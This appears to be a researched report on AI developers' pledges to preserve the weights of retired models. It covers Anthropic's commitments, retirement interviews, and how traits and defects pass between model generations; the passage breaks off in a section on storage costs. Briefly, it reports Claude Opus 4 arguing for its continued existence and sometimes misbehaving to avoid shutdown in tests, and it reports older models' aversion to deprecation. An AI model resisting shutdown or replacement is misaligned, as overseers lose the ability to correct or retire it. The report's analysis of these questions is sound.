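# Developer Commitments to Preserve the Weights of Retired AI Models

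## What happens to a model when it is replaced

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, replace them every year or two. After releasing a newer model, the company announces a date after which customers can no longer use the old one. Some developers have promised to keep the old model's files. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave the fullest such promise in November 2025. The files matter to more people than the customers who liked the old model, because developers use existing models to help train new ones, and a fault in a model may persist in its successors long after it is retired.

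### Weights and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that converts text into numbers and passes them through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's weights as the numbers that represent the strengths of these connections. During training, the network makes a prediction, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting weights, together with the model's code, determine how the model behaves. Engineers don't write the weights themselves and couldn't recreate them from a description of the model. A developer could train a substitute from scratch, but the report puts the cost for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a second run would be very unlikely to produce the same weights.

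Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training and at release. Pre-training gives the model general knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Both phases can produce many checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 16 billion parameters and released checkpoints from six separate stages. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses 504 pre-training checkpoints from 30 series of models. "Keeping the model" can therefore mean keeping only the weights that customers used, or also keeping earlier checkpoints as a record of how that version developed.

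A checkpoint is enough to run a model. To resume training where it stopped, a developer also needs the values stored by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The weights and optimizer values together make up the training state.

Researchers use the term "base model" loosely. Bengio and colleagues use it for the model that pre-training produces. Researchers who study a single training step often use it more broadly, for the model as it was before that step, even if it had already been through post-training. From here on, this report uses the broader meaning.

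### Out of service, still on disk

To serve a model to the public, a company has to load copies of its weights onto specialised chips and keep them ready for requests at any hour. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic explains that it withdraws old models because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Stored weights don't use any of these chips, so a company can end public access to a model and still keep its weights.

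Outsiders cannot tell a stored model from a deleted one, because a request to a retired Claude model returns an error message in either case. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, warn that published retirement dates do not show that the weights have been destroyed. The dates also do not show that the weights have been kept, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's word.

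A retired model is sometimes still available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it accessible. Normally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, public access ends and the weights stay inside the company. The retirement date can also depend on where the customer bought access. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was retired from Anthropic's own service on 19 February 2026 but had a later shutdown date on Google Cloud, as Ku and Siddiqui point out. Some models have no retirement date because the developer published the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model) and cannot recall the copies.

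### The four stages

Anthropic sorts its models into four stages on a public page, *Model deprecations*. Anthropic fully supports and recommends active models. A legacy model gets no further updates and may be withdrawn next. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic no longer recommends it and has assigned it a replacement and a retirement date. A retired model is no longer available, and requests to it fail. Not every model visibly passes through all four stages. The current table lists models as active, deprecated or retired, but none as legacy.

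Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a recent example of a replaced model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire the model and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its place. It retired the model on 30 November 2026, about fourteen months after the date in the model's identifier, 29 September 2025. Developers had 61 days' notice, and Anthropic promises at least 60 for publicly released models.

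The "replacement" column on that page lists the model Anthropic now recommends to customers, and doesn't show which model descended from which. Anthropic revises it as new models appear. For Claude 2, which Anthropic retired in July 2025, the column currently lists Claude Opus 4.8, a model that did not exist at the time.

Other companies use different terms and timelines. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI calls the announcement "deprecation" and the end of service "shutdown", and promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown date and sets the actual date later.

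### The pace of replacement

The best available data on how long models last is a small census, compiled by Siddiqui, of 22 retirements at three providers. Ku and Siddiqui recomputed its figures from the original data file. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months and the mean was 18.72. The intervals ranged from 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 were under two years.

These figures give little more than an order of magnitude. The census does not claim to cover every retirement. It checked where the retirement dates came from, but did not establish when each model first became available on each service. At least one end date was still only planned when the census was published, and Google had already moved it by a few days. Like any such list, the census can include only models that have an end date, so a model still running after three years does not raise the median,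 and typical lifespans may be somewhat longer than sixteen months.

Anthropic's own table, however, suggests that its recent models have been retired sooner. The six Claude models with 2024 dates in their identifiers were retired 12 to 25 months after those dates, while the five 2025 models retired so far lasted 12 to 14 months. The date in an identifier may not be the exact release date. For active models, Anthropic gives a tentative earliest retirement date, which is 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2.

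The pace of retirement can make biomedical research hard to reproduce. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions in biomedical abstracts of the 50 language models that researchers had used most often. In 42% of these mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper was published or was due to be retired within two years. In 256 cases it had been retired before publication, so readers could never have rerun the work through the ordinary service. Only about one mention in eight was of an open-weight model, which does not pose the same problem in the same form.

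### How an older model shapes a newer one

Retiring a model matters to more than customers and historians, because developers use existing models to help train their successors. They do this in three main ways.

The most direct way for an older model to shape a new one is to write training examples for it. A developer gives the older model a large number of prompts, filters the answers, and trains the new model to produce similar ones. Researchers call this distillation when the aim is to transfer the abilities of a stronger "teacher" model to a "student". The Chinese developer DeepSeek used reasoning texts from its R1 model to fine-tune other models, including DeepSeek-V3. The method does not always need much data. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems.

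Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and training pushes the new model towards the better answer and away from the worse. Models can supply both the answers and the marks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger models generated and ranked the answers for Zephyr, a small open model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the same practice in detail for OLMo 3, a family of models whose makers document the whole training process. In 125,000 of its pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. For another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models. None of these named models is an earlier OLMo.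 A model's ancestors, in this sense, may belong to other companies, so a single company's archive may not contain them all.

An older model can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the new model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Humans once did most of the grading, either directly or by ranking answers to train a separate "reward model" that predicted their choices. A language model is faster and cheaper, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a drawback that the result may inherit the grader's biases. The older model can therefore influence the new one through its scores alone, without any of its text entering the training data.

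Anthropic uses Claude to produce synthetic data that can be used to train future versions, according to the post that introduced Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The data include sample conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses. The post does not identify which Claude model supplied data for which successor, so people outside the company cannot trace these links between models.

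### Lineage, inherited defects and comparison

A lineage is a series of models in which each helps to produce the training data or the rewards of the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term slightly more narrowly, counting only training data. Some researchers also use "lineage" for the successive checkpoints of one model. In the paper's experiment, every generation began as a fresh copy of the same base model and trained only on number sequences that the previous generation had written, yet a planted preference for owls was still measurable after ten generations. No generation inherited the weights of the one before it, so the preference passed on only through outputs.

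A preference for owls is harmless, but a model can acquire unwanted traits in the same general way, from an earlier model's outputs or judgements. Such a trait is called an inherited defect. Showing that a defect was inherited is harder than showing that it exists, because two models may share a fault for other reasons. Both may have learned it from the same web pages, or the same training method may produce it each time. Besides finding the fault in both models, an investigator needs to know what data passed between them, and usually needs other models to test as well.

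A reference model is an older or separate model against which someone compares a new one. Vo and colleagues used the untouched base model. It mentioned owls in none of its 300 test answers, so owls in a later generation's answers could count as a sign of transmission. In reinforcement learning, "reference model" often means a copy that the training process uses to penalise the new model for drifting too far from it. Using such a copy in training does not mean that anyone has examined the resulting model.

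A comparison audit is a planned test of a new model against one or more reference models. Someone decides in advance what to test, asks each model the same questions under the same conditions, and records the results.

A small reanalysis by Ku and Siddiqui suggests why a replacement model is not a substitute for the original. Groq, which hosts open-weight models, had told its customers to move from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Both models had already answered the same fifty approve-or-decline cases, three times each. The usual decision differed on 19 of the fifty cases, and approvals fell from 23 to 6. The two models ran with different settings and the test wasn't designed for this comparison, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a customer who only changed the model's name in their code would have had no warning of any difference.

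When a model is retired, most customers change the model name in their code. Kim examined thousands of code changes in public software projects that moved away from withdrawn models. About 93% simply replaced the old name with the new one, and only 11% added any check or evaluation line. An estimated 82% were made after the shutdown date, when the old model was unavailable and a new side-by-side test was impossible. Some of these teams may have run tests that don't appear in the code. Outside researchers also lose access to retired models for comparative studies, which Anthropic lists among the downsides of retirement. Once a closed model is retired, normally only the developer can still run it.

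The two questions about any retired model are whether its files still exist in a form that someone can load and run, and whether anyone compares it with the new model.

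## What developers have promised

Anthropic's pledge of 4 November 2025 addresses the first of these questions, whether the files survive. It is a few paragraphs long, published on the company's website, and its scope depends on the wording of two or three sentences.

### The text of Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of "all publicly released models" and of all models it deploys "for significant internal use moving forward". The first group appears to include every Claude model ever available to the public, even those Anthropic had already retired. The second group is vaguer because Anthropic does not define "significant". The phrase "moving forward" also seems to exclude internal models that Anthropic had stopped using before November 2025.

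Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* contains a later version of the promise, which covers models that the company has "deployed or used significantly internally". "Deployed" is broader than "publicly released" because it would include a model offered only to selected customers. Anthropic may not have intended any difference, but anyone holding the company to the promise would have to choose between the two texts.

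The promise lasts, "at minimum", for the lifetime of Anthropic as a company. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the pledge but noted that this term makes the models' preservation depend on the company's survival. Anthropic could instead commit to having someone else take over the files until it is safe to publish them. Anthropic writes in its constitution that it will "try to find a way" to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist, but this is an intention, with no named successor and no money set aside. Anthropic also doesn't explain what would happen after a merger or a sale, when new owners might not feel bound by the promise.

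The constitution also adds an exception to the original pledge. Anthropic will keep the weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete them. Anthropic does not say what other cases might count as extreme.

One possible reason to break a preservation promise is that a model turns out to be too dangerous to keep. In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagined a Claude model that was found, after some time in use, to be extremely good at building biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. As long as the weights existed, an outsider could steal them, or an AI system could copy them out of the company. Häggström concluded that Anthropic should break its promise in that situation and, since the situation is plausible, should not have made the promise. *Model weight preservation* (2026), an essay from a blog about digital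 minds, calls this concern "fairly compelling" and adds that a promise with safety exceptions is easier to believe than an absolute one.

Deletion could also destroy useful evidence. If the dangerous model had already written training data for other models, its weights would be some of the best evidence of what it had passed on. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested a compromise: keep such a model offline in a maximum-security facility, let safety researchers study it there, and set a date for permanent deletion. The "extreme cases" wording would allow either this compromise or immediate deletion.

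### The report and the interview

Anthropic also promises to write a post-deployment report whenever it deprecates a model, and to keep the report with the weights. Its staff interview the model in one or more sessions about its development and use, record all the answers, and take particular care to document any preferences about how Anthropic should develop and deploy future models. The company keeps the transcripts with its own analysis of the deployment. It does not promise to publish any of this or to act on the preferences, though it will "consider low-cost responses".

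Before announcing the pledge, Anthropic tried the interview process on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's responses were generally neutral about its retirement and included requests to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a support page for users who had to switch models.

Several people who had talked to Sonnet 3.6 at length did not believe the neutral answers. Mowshowitz quotes one who said the model reacted to the news like a person with a fatal diagnosis, and another who wanted trusted outsiders to conduct some of the interviews, because recent Claude models are more reserved with Anthropic's employees. Mowshowitz was reluctant to treat either version as the real one, since a language model adapts to whoever is talking to it. Anthropic has since acknowledged in *An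 update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that a model's answers can be biased by the context, its confidence that the interview is genuine, and its trust in the company.

Interviews are a poor way to find inherited defects. A model that had picked up a preference from number sequences, as in the owl experiment, probably couldn't report the preference, let alone its source. Test results would be more useful to a later investigator, but Anthropic does not specify whether the post-deployment report will contain any.

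### Why Anthropic keeps old models

Anthropic presents the pledge as a way to reduce four harms of retiring models. The first is a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when testers left it no other option, it sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down. The second falls on users who value a particular model, and the third on researchers, who lose access to past models. The fourth, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

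None of the four reasons is to catch inherited defects. The closest is the research reason, because Anthropic writes that there is still a lot to learn from past models, "especially in comparison to their modern counterparts". Someone with access to the archive could use it to look for a fault that had passed from an old model to a new one. But Anthropic mentions comparison as something researchers lose when a model is retired, not as a check the company will carry out before releasing a successor.

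The research reason is also the least disputed. Häggström finds it uncontroversial and accepts the commercial case for pleasing users, but rejects the safety reason. Häggström argues that a company that has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its AI should not have built and deployed that AI. Mowshowitz argues that future models will learn from their training data how developers treated earlier ones, so a developer that wants their cooperation should start building a good record now, while doing so takes few resources. The two positions are partly compatible, because Häggström objects to deploying an AI that a company must avoid provoking, and Mowshowitz's advice is for companies that have already done so.

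The welfare reason assumes that a model, or something associated with it, can have interests, and that storing the weights serves them. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the first assumption. The software developer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismisses it and calls current models a "stateless bag of floating point numbers", but he is completely in favour of archiving weights for other reasons. Häggström thinks the question is unresolved and that some precaution is justified.

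*Model weight preservation* concentrates on the second assumption. Even if something associated with a model can be harmed, it is unclear what that thing is. It could be the model in the abstract, a particular machine running it, or a single conversation, which may pass through several machines. The essay compares stored weights to DNA. If someone kept your DNA and used it after your death to create people who led happy lives, you would not have survived, and their happiness would not make up for anything you had suffered. One could object that weights, unlike DNA, encode the model's psychology, but the essay replies that an exact psychological double of you in a distant galaxy would not count as your survival either.

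Keeping every machine that ever ran a model might be better than keeping one copy of the weights, but it would cost vastly more. The essay's cheaper suggestions include preserving the first machine that held the weights, in case survival depends on a chain of copying that began there, and asking models in their retirement interviews what they would prefer. When the essay's author asked, instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly, though the essay does not treat such answers as reliable. It supports Anthropic's pledge mainly as a precedent, because an AI company acted partly for the sake of its models and chose not to do something irreversible.

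The same doubt affects the safety reason for preserving weights. A capable model might decide that it would not survive as a stored file, just as a person does not survive as a DNA sample. The promise of storage would then give it little reason to accept being shut down.

### Claude Opus 3 and the question of access

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process under the pledge. Anthropic went beyond what the pledge required by keeping the model available to all paying subscribers of its chat service and letting developers apply for access, which it promised to grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it, and because the company had considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it was released in March 2024.

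In the retirement interviews, Opus 3 expressed interest in continuing to share its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The plan was for Opus 3 to write weekly essays for at least three months, and for staff to review and post them without editing. Anthropic set a high bar for vetoing content. It also said it was not committing to similar treatment for every future model.

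Opus 3 seems to have kept its special status. In October 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), still described it as available to paying users. Anthropic has meanwhile retired six more models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 3, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. On its deprecations page, Anthropic writes that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but gives no date.

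According to IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition*, members of a forum for people with AI companions petitioned Anthropic to keep Sonnet 4.5 running. Some of them had moved to it after losing OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anthropic still announced the model's retirement in September 2026. This did not break its pledge, which covers storing the model but not keeping it available to users.

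Tessera and Janus (2025), who founded the language model research group Anima Labs, make this objection in general terms in *On Deprecations*. They argue that companies should avoid withdrawing models even if they keep the weights. A stored file makes it possible to run the model again, but it does not maintain the conversations, working relationships and communities that formed around the model. A model that a company could bring back but never does is, in practice, gone. They propose handing old models to a non-profit foundation or an internal team that would serve them in small volumes. If a company must retire a model, they say, it should at least wait until demand has fallen.

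In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of the same group, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own deprecation and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that they may have had more training to view situations like shutdown positively, which Anthropic describes in the pledge as part of its answer to shutdown avoidance.

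Anthropic has responded to demands for access by citing the cost of serving each additional model. Mowshowitz accepts that the cost is real. Engineers have to keep an old model compatible with changing systems, and the company must either reserve chips for occasional requests or make users wait while the weights load. He still thinks Anthropic should keep its major models available, at a higher price and with worse performance if necessary, partly so that people can do research on them. Access also matters for studying inherited defects, because without it only Anthropic can compare the archived models.

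### What other developers have said

Six months before Anthropic's pledge, when GPT-4 left ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said something similar to part of it in a farewell post addressed to the model. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would "proudly keep your weights on a special hard drive" and give them to historians one day. Altman may well have meant it, but the post concerned a single model and set no minimum term, and OpenAI could disregard it without breaking any stated policy.

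Another of Altman's remarks suggests that such statements deserve limited weight. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after an outcry. ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users* reports that Altman assured users they would have "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. OpenAI later gave them 15 days' notice.

In that notice, dated 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, that newer models now offered more of the warmth people liked in it, and that retiring old models let the company focus on those most people use. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. The notice contains nothing about what would happen to the weights.

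Supporters of GPT-4o have since asked OpenAI about this, and 量子位 reports that their demands have become steadily more modest. The largest petition, which had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, asked OpenAI to keep the model available. A later one asked it to publish the weights under a non-commercial research licence and drew 472 signatures. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version under an open licence. It argued that OpenAI itself had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in its safety assessment. Failing that, the coalition wanted OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the model. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded.

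OpenAI will remove the remaining GPT-4o snapshots from its API on 14 January 2027, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that OpenAI now plans to generally retire models once they are two generations old, which frees computing capacity for newer ones. Freeing capacity is a reason to stop serving a model, but not to delete its weights.

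There is less to report about Google, xAI and Meta. Google's recent changes concern service. According to TecAdmin, from 1 December 2026 Google automatically sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models, so a customer's program keeps working but the responses come from a different model. On promises about weights, Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026), he added that Anthropic was the only lab that took model welfare seriously enough to try to address it. The impressions of one well-informed commentator make it unlikely that another large developer has made an equally broad pledge, but they do not rule out narrower promises.

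Meta has instead published the weights of its Llama models. Publication does not oblige anyone to keep a copy, and a little-used model could still disappear. But its survival no longer depends on a promise from the developer, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the old model beside a new one. This makes a published model more useful for tracing defects than one that a company has promised to preserve but keeps private. Developers usually publish the finished model without its training data, however, which limits this tracing.

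Anthropic shows little sign of planning to publish the weights of its retired models. According to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026), in July 2026 it was the only major AI lab that had not signed an open letter on open weights. Signing a letter is a much smaller step than releasing a particular model. Mowshowitz thinks it is unreasonable to expect Anthropic to publish its retired models, because the weights would expose trade secrets. He also doubts that publication would be good for the models, if they have any welfare, since strangers could then do whatever they liked with them.

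### What Anthropic's pledge leaves out

Anthropic promises to keep models, which most naturally means one set of weights for each model it released or used. Anthropic does not mention base models or intermediate checkpoints. An investigator who finds the same fault in an old model and its successor will want to know whether the successor had the fault before it trained on the old model's outputs. Checking this requires a copy of the successor from before that training, like the untouched base model in the owl experiment. Anthropic has not promised to keep such copies, though it may do so.

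The commitment less clearly covers graders and models that generate training data. Suppose Anthropic builds a model only to score answers during one training run. Few employees would have used it, but its scores could have affected every answer the new model gives. Whether that counts as "significant internal use" depends on whether Anthropic measures significance by the amount of use or by its effects. Anthropic also cannot promise to preserve models from other companies, because it does not have their weights.

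The pledge also does not mention training data, although defects pass from one model to another through the data or scores that the first produces for the second. It does not mention the software that runs the model either. *Model weight preservation* assumes that "preserving weights" is shorthand for keeping the model's architecture and code too. This is sensible because the weights would be of little use without them, but Anthropic does not state it.

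The pledge also gives outsiders no right to use the archive. Anthropic writes that it will have "the ability to make past models available again", but reserves the decision for itself. The company offers no proof that the files exist, such as a public inventory or an independent inspection.

Finally, Anthropic has not committed to comparing any archived model with a new one. It says its post-deployment reports complement its pre-release assessments, so each model is evaluated at the start and end of its working life. Those two evaluations can show what the company learned about a model in between, but not what the next model took from it. The deprecations page recommends that customers test their applications on the new model well before the old one is retired, but customers would run those tests on their own tasks and have no particular reason to look for inherited faults.

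### Who could enforce the pledge

No one outside Anthropic has an obvious way to enforce the promise. Anthropic made it in a statement on a website, and names no outside body that can inspect the archive and no penalty if a file goes missing. A customer might argue that the company had misled the public, and a consumer-protection authority might investigate, but either would probably have to show that the promise had mattered to people who paid for the service. They would also have to discover the breach first, and outsiders cannot tell a deleted model from a stored one. They would most likely learn of it from an employee.

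Anthropic can also change the terms. Its November 2025 pledge had no exceptions, but the constitution now has one for extreme cases, and Anthropic says the constitution is likely to change in important ways. Smaller terms have changed too. In an earlier version of the deprecations page, Anthropic defined a deprecated model as one that new customers could no longer use, but the current definition doesn't exclude new customers.

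Anthropic still has reasons to keep its word. It calls the commitment small and low-cost, so breaking it would save little and could embarrass the company considerably. Anthropic also trains Claude on the constitution, which says the company does not delete weights. If Anthropic deleted them and the news got out, later models could learn from their training data that the company had misled earlier ones, which would damage the trust it says it wants to build. Deliberate deletion therefore seems less likely than neglect, in which the weights survive but nobody has kept what is needed to run them.

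## What an archive must contain and what it costs

Running a retired model requires its weights and the code, settings and instructions that the company used while the model was in service. Most of the public evidence on what goes wrong without them comes from open-weight models, because several companies run the same weights and outsiders can compare the results. A developer that restored its own model after ten years would face similar problems, and many of the people who built the system would have left by then.

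### Running the model as customers knew it

The architecture code defines the network's layers and the calculation each one performs. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each piece of text, according to *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used open-source program for running language models. The code must apply the right rule for choosing those parameters. Without the code, an engineer would have to guess such rules from the names and sizes of the blocks of numbers in the weights file. Some wrong guesses would crash the program. Others would produce a model that wrote fluently but less well than the original, which is worse because the mistake might go unnoticed.

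The tokenizer splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each a number. The model was trained with one particular numbering. With a different tokenizer, the same number would stand for a different piece of text, and the model's answers would be gibberish.

Chat models also need a template that marks where each message begins and ends and how the model should request a tool, such as a web search. A faulty template is hard to spot because the model still answers most questions sensibly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to make Kimi K2 call tools as reliably on vLLM as it did on Moonshot's own service, and advises using only copies of the model with templates from after a particular update. An archive of Kimi K2 made just before that update would contain a faulty template even though its weights were correct.

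The numerical format is the number of bits the computer uses for each weight. Rounding the weights to fewer bits makes a model cheaper to run but can change some of its answers. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, gives the size of Kimi K2.6 as about 2 TB at 16 bits and 594 GB at 4 bits. A company may train a model in one format and serve it in another, so the archive should hold the version that customers used, and the more precise original if there was one. Labelling the weights "4-bit" isn't enough, because, as Willison points out, users can't necessarily predict how well a model will perform even when a host discloses its format.

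Inference software loads the weights onto the chips and generates the text. It relies on other software, often in specific versions. For example, Discoverer's instructions for Kimi K2.6 require one library to be version 4.57.1 or later, but earlier than 5.0.0. If an engineer installed the newest release in 2036, the model might not load. The usual precaution is to save a container image, which packages the inference software with all the libraries it needs.

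A container image does not include the chips, which also go out of date. A model can be moved to different chips, at least over short periods. In July 2026 the cloud company Hyperstack ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Nvidia H100 chips, which the official instructions did not list as suitable. But the H100 was only one generation behind the recommended chips, and the software still supported it. Moving a model across five generations would probably take much more work.

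A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company puts before the user's first message. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, asked 13 models to continue passages of English and Czech text. Without a system prompt, the chat models tended to summarise or discuss the passage instead. To imitate the original ChatGPT, they had to use a leaked copy of its system prompt, and they added an instruction to continue the text. When they put that instruction before the passage, the model often refused and produced about half the text they wanted, so they moved the instruction to the end. An archive therefore needs the exact prompt and its position, and since companies revise their prompts while a model is in use, it needs every version with its dates.

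The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and sampling settings control how the software picks one. At a temperature of 0, it takes the most likely token, and at 1 it draws from the model's own probabilities. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of the discrepancies the company investigated to wrong settings of this kind. The company then fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 whenever its model reasons before answering. Scores on one benchmark still differed sharply between its own service and other companies' services, and it found that such differences were widespread.

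Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and some are language models with their own weights. Without the filters, a restored model may answer requests that the public service would have blocked, and an investigator could overestimate how dangerous that service was. An investigator reading old logs could make the opposite mistake and attribute the filters' refusals to the model. It makes sense to keep the filters and to be able to switch them off, because someone looking for a defect in the model will want to see its unfiltered answers.

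Some parts of a service can't go into any archive. A model that searched the web in 2025 read pages that have since changed or disappeared. The developer can save the definitions of the tools and some recorded search results, which is enough to replay old conversations but not to hold new ones under the same conditions.

### Test restorations

Restoring a model from an archive is the only reliable way to check that the archive is complete. Before retirement, the developer would run a fixed set of prompts through the live service and save the answers. Every year or two, engineers would then retrieve a stored copy, load it on a machine containing only the archived material, run the same prompts and compare the answers. Ideally these engineers would not have worked on the model, since the original team might fill a gap from memory without noticing it.

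EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* already does something similar for live services. It sends Moonshot's official test prompts to another company's copy of Kimi K2 and compares the results with a baseline from Moonshot. It checks which tools the model called, with what inputs, and why each answer ended. A developer could use the same method to compare a model's current outputs with its earlier ones.

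Each gap would show up differently. If code or a library is missing, the model probably won't start. With the wrong tokenizer, it produces nonsense. A wrong template or numerical format might lower the scores only slightly, especially on tool use, so the test set has to include tasks that depend on them. If the model refuses more requests or gives much longer answers than before, the system prompt and the sampling settings are the first things to check.

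A comparison that required identical text would often reject a perfect restoration, because a model in normal service does not always repeat itself. In the approve-or-decline experiment that Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed, repeating a question at temperature 0 changed the decision in 2% of model-case combinations. It changed the wording of the explanation in 40% of combinations for the two Llama models and 24% for the two GPT-OSS models. Comparing decisions would work better, as would comparing next-token probabilities if the developer saved them.

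The developer also has to know how much the original model's decisions varied, and a handful of repetitions can't establish that. If an engineer asks the same question *n* times and gets the same decision every time, the Wilson interval, which Ku and Siddiqui use, puts the upper limit on the true rate of different decisions at 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), with 95% confidence. After 30 repetitions the limit is about 11%, and getting it below 2.4% takes 157 repetitions. The calculation assumes that the repetitions are independent, which may not hold on shared servers. The developer should collect the repetitions before retirement, because they are easy to run while the model is still in service and impossible if the restoration fails.

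Ku and Siddiqui propose a standard package of records for organisations that use a model in important decisions. It includes the model's version, the date and time, the instructions, the sampling settings, the tools and the raw answers. It also includes the provider's "fingerprint" of the serving system, if there is one, and a note of whether anyone can still run the model. They designed the package for defending individual decisions, and a customer could assemble most of it without the weights. A developer's archive needs the same records and the model itself.

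### Tracing where a defect came from

A complete copy of the service lets an investigator confirm that a retired model had a fault. The investigator needs material from training to find out how the model acquired the fault or whether it passed the fault on to other models.

Intermediate checkpoints help to show when the fault arose. Suppose a developer saved 100 of them and the final model has the fault. The investigator tests the fiftieth checkpoint, then the middle one of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. If the fault stays once it has appeared, the investigator needs about seven tests to find the two neighbouring checkpoints it arose between. If it comes and goes, or grows gradually, the search takes longer and the answer is less precise. The most valuable checkpoints are those from just before and just after the model trained on another model's outputs.

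Dating the fault narrows the list of causes but doesn't prove any of them. For stronger evidence, the investigator can return to the earlier checkpoint, repeat the training without the suspect data, and see whether the fault still appears. This requires the full training state. A run restarted without the optimizer's values follows a different course, so the investigator couldn't be sure that removing the data made the difference. Repeating a long stretch of pre-training would be extremely expensive. Repeating a short fine-tuning stage is much more realistic, and this is often when developers train on the outputs of older models.

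Data records have to identify which model wrote each example, what prompt it was answering, and which filters the example passed, because the examples alone may not be enough. Nobody reading the number sequences in the owl experiment would have suspected anything, but an investigator with a record of which model wrote them would have known which model to test. To repeat a training run closely, engineers also need the order of the examples and the random seeds (the starting values from which a computer generates its "random" choices).

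If a reward model or another grader scored answers during training, the archive should keep the grader, any written instructions for it, and the scores. An investigator can then give the grader pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected fault. If it consistently scores the faulty answer higher, training probably encouraged the fault. Without the grader, the investigator has only the old scores, which may not cover any such pairs.

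Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, quoted in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), had earlier proposed preserving even more, so that people could later revive advanced AI systems and improve their lives. Ideally, developers would save the complete state of every running copy when it stopped. Failing that, they would keep enough to recreate it exactly, including the training data, the random seeds and users' inputs. Forethought asks when this would be compatible with users' privacy, which is a serious obstacle for a service with millions of users. An investigation of defects doesn't need every conversation, but investigators would want almost all of the other material.

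### The price of storage

The cost of keeping a model depends on four quantities:

monthly cost = parameters × bytes per parameter × copies × price per byte per month

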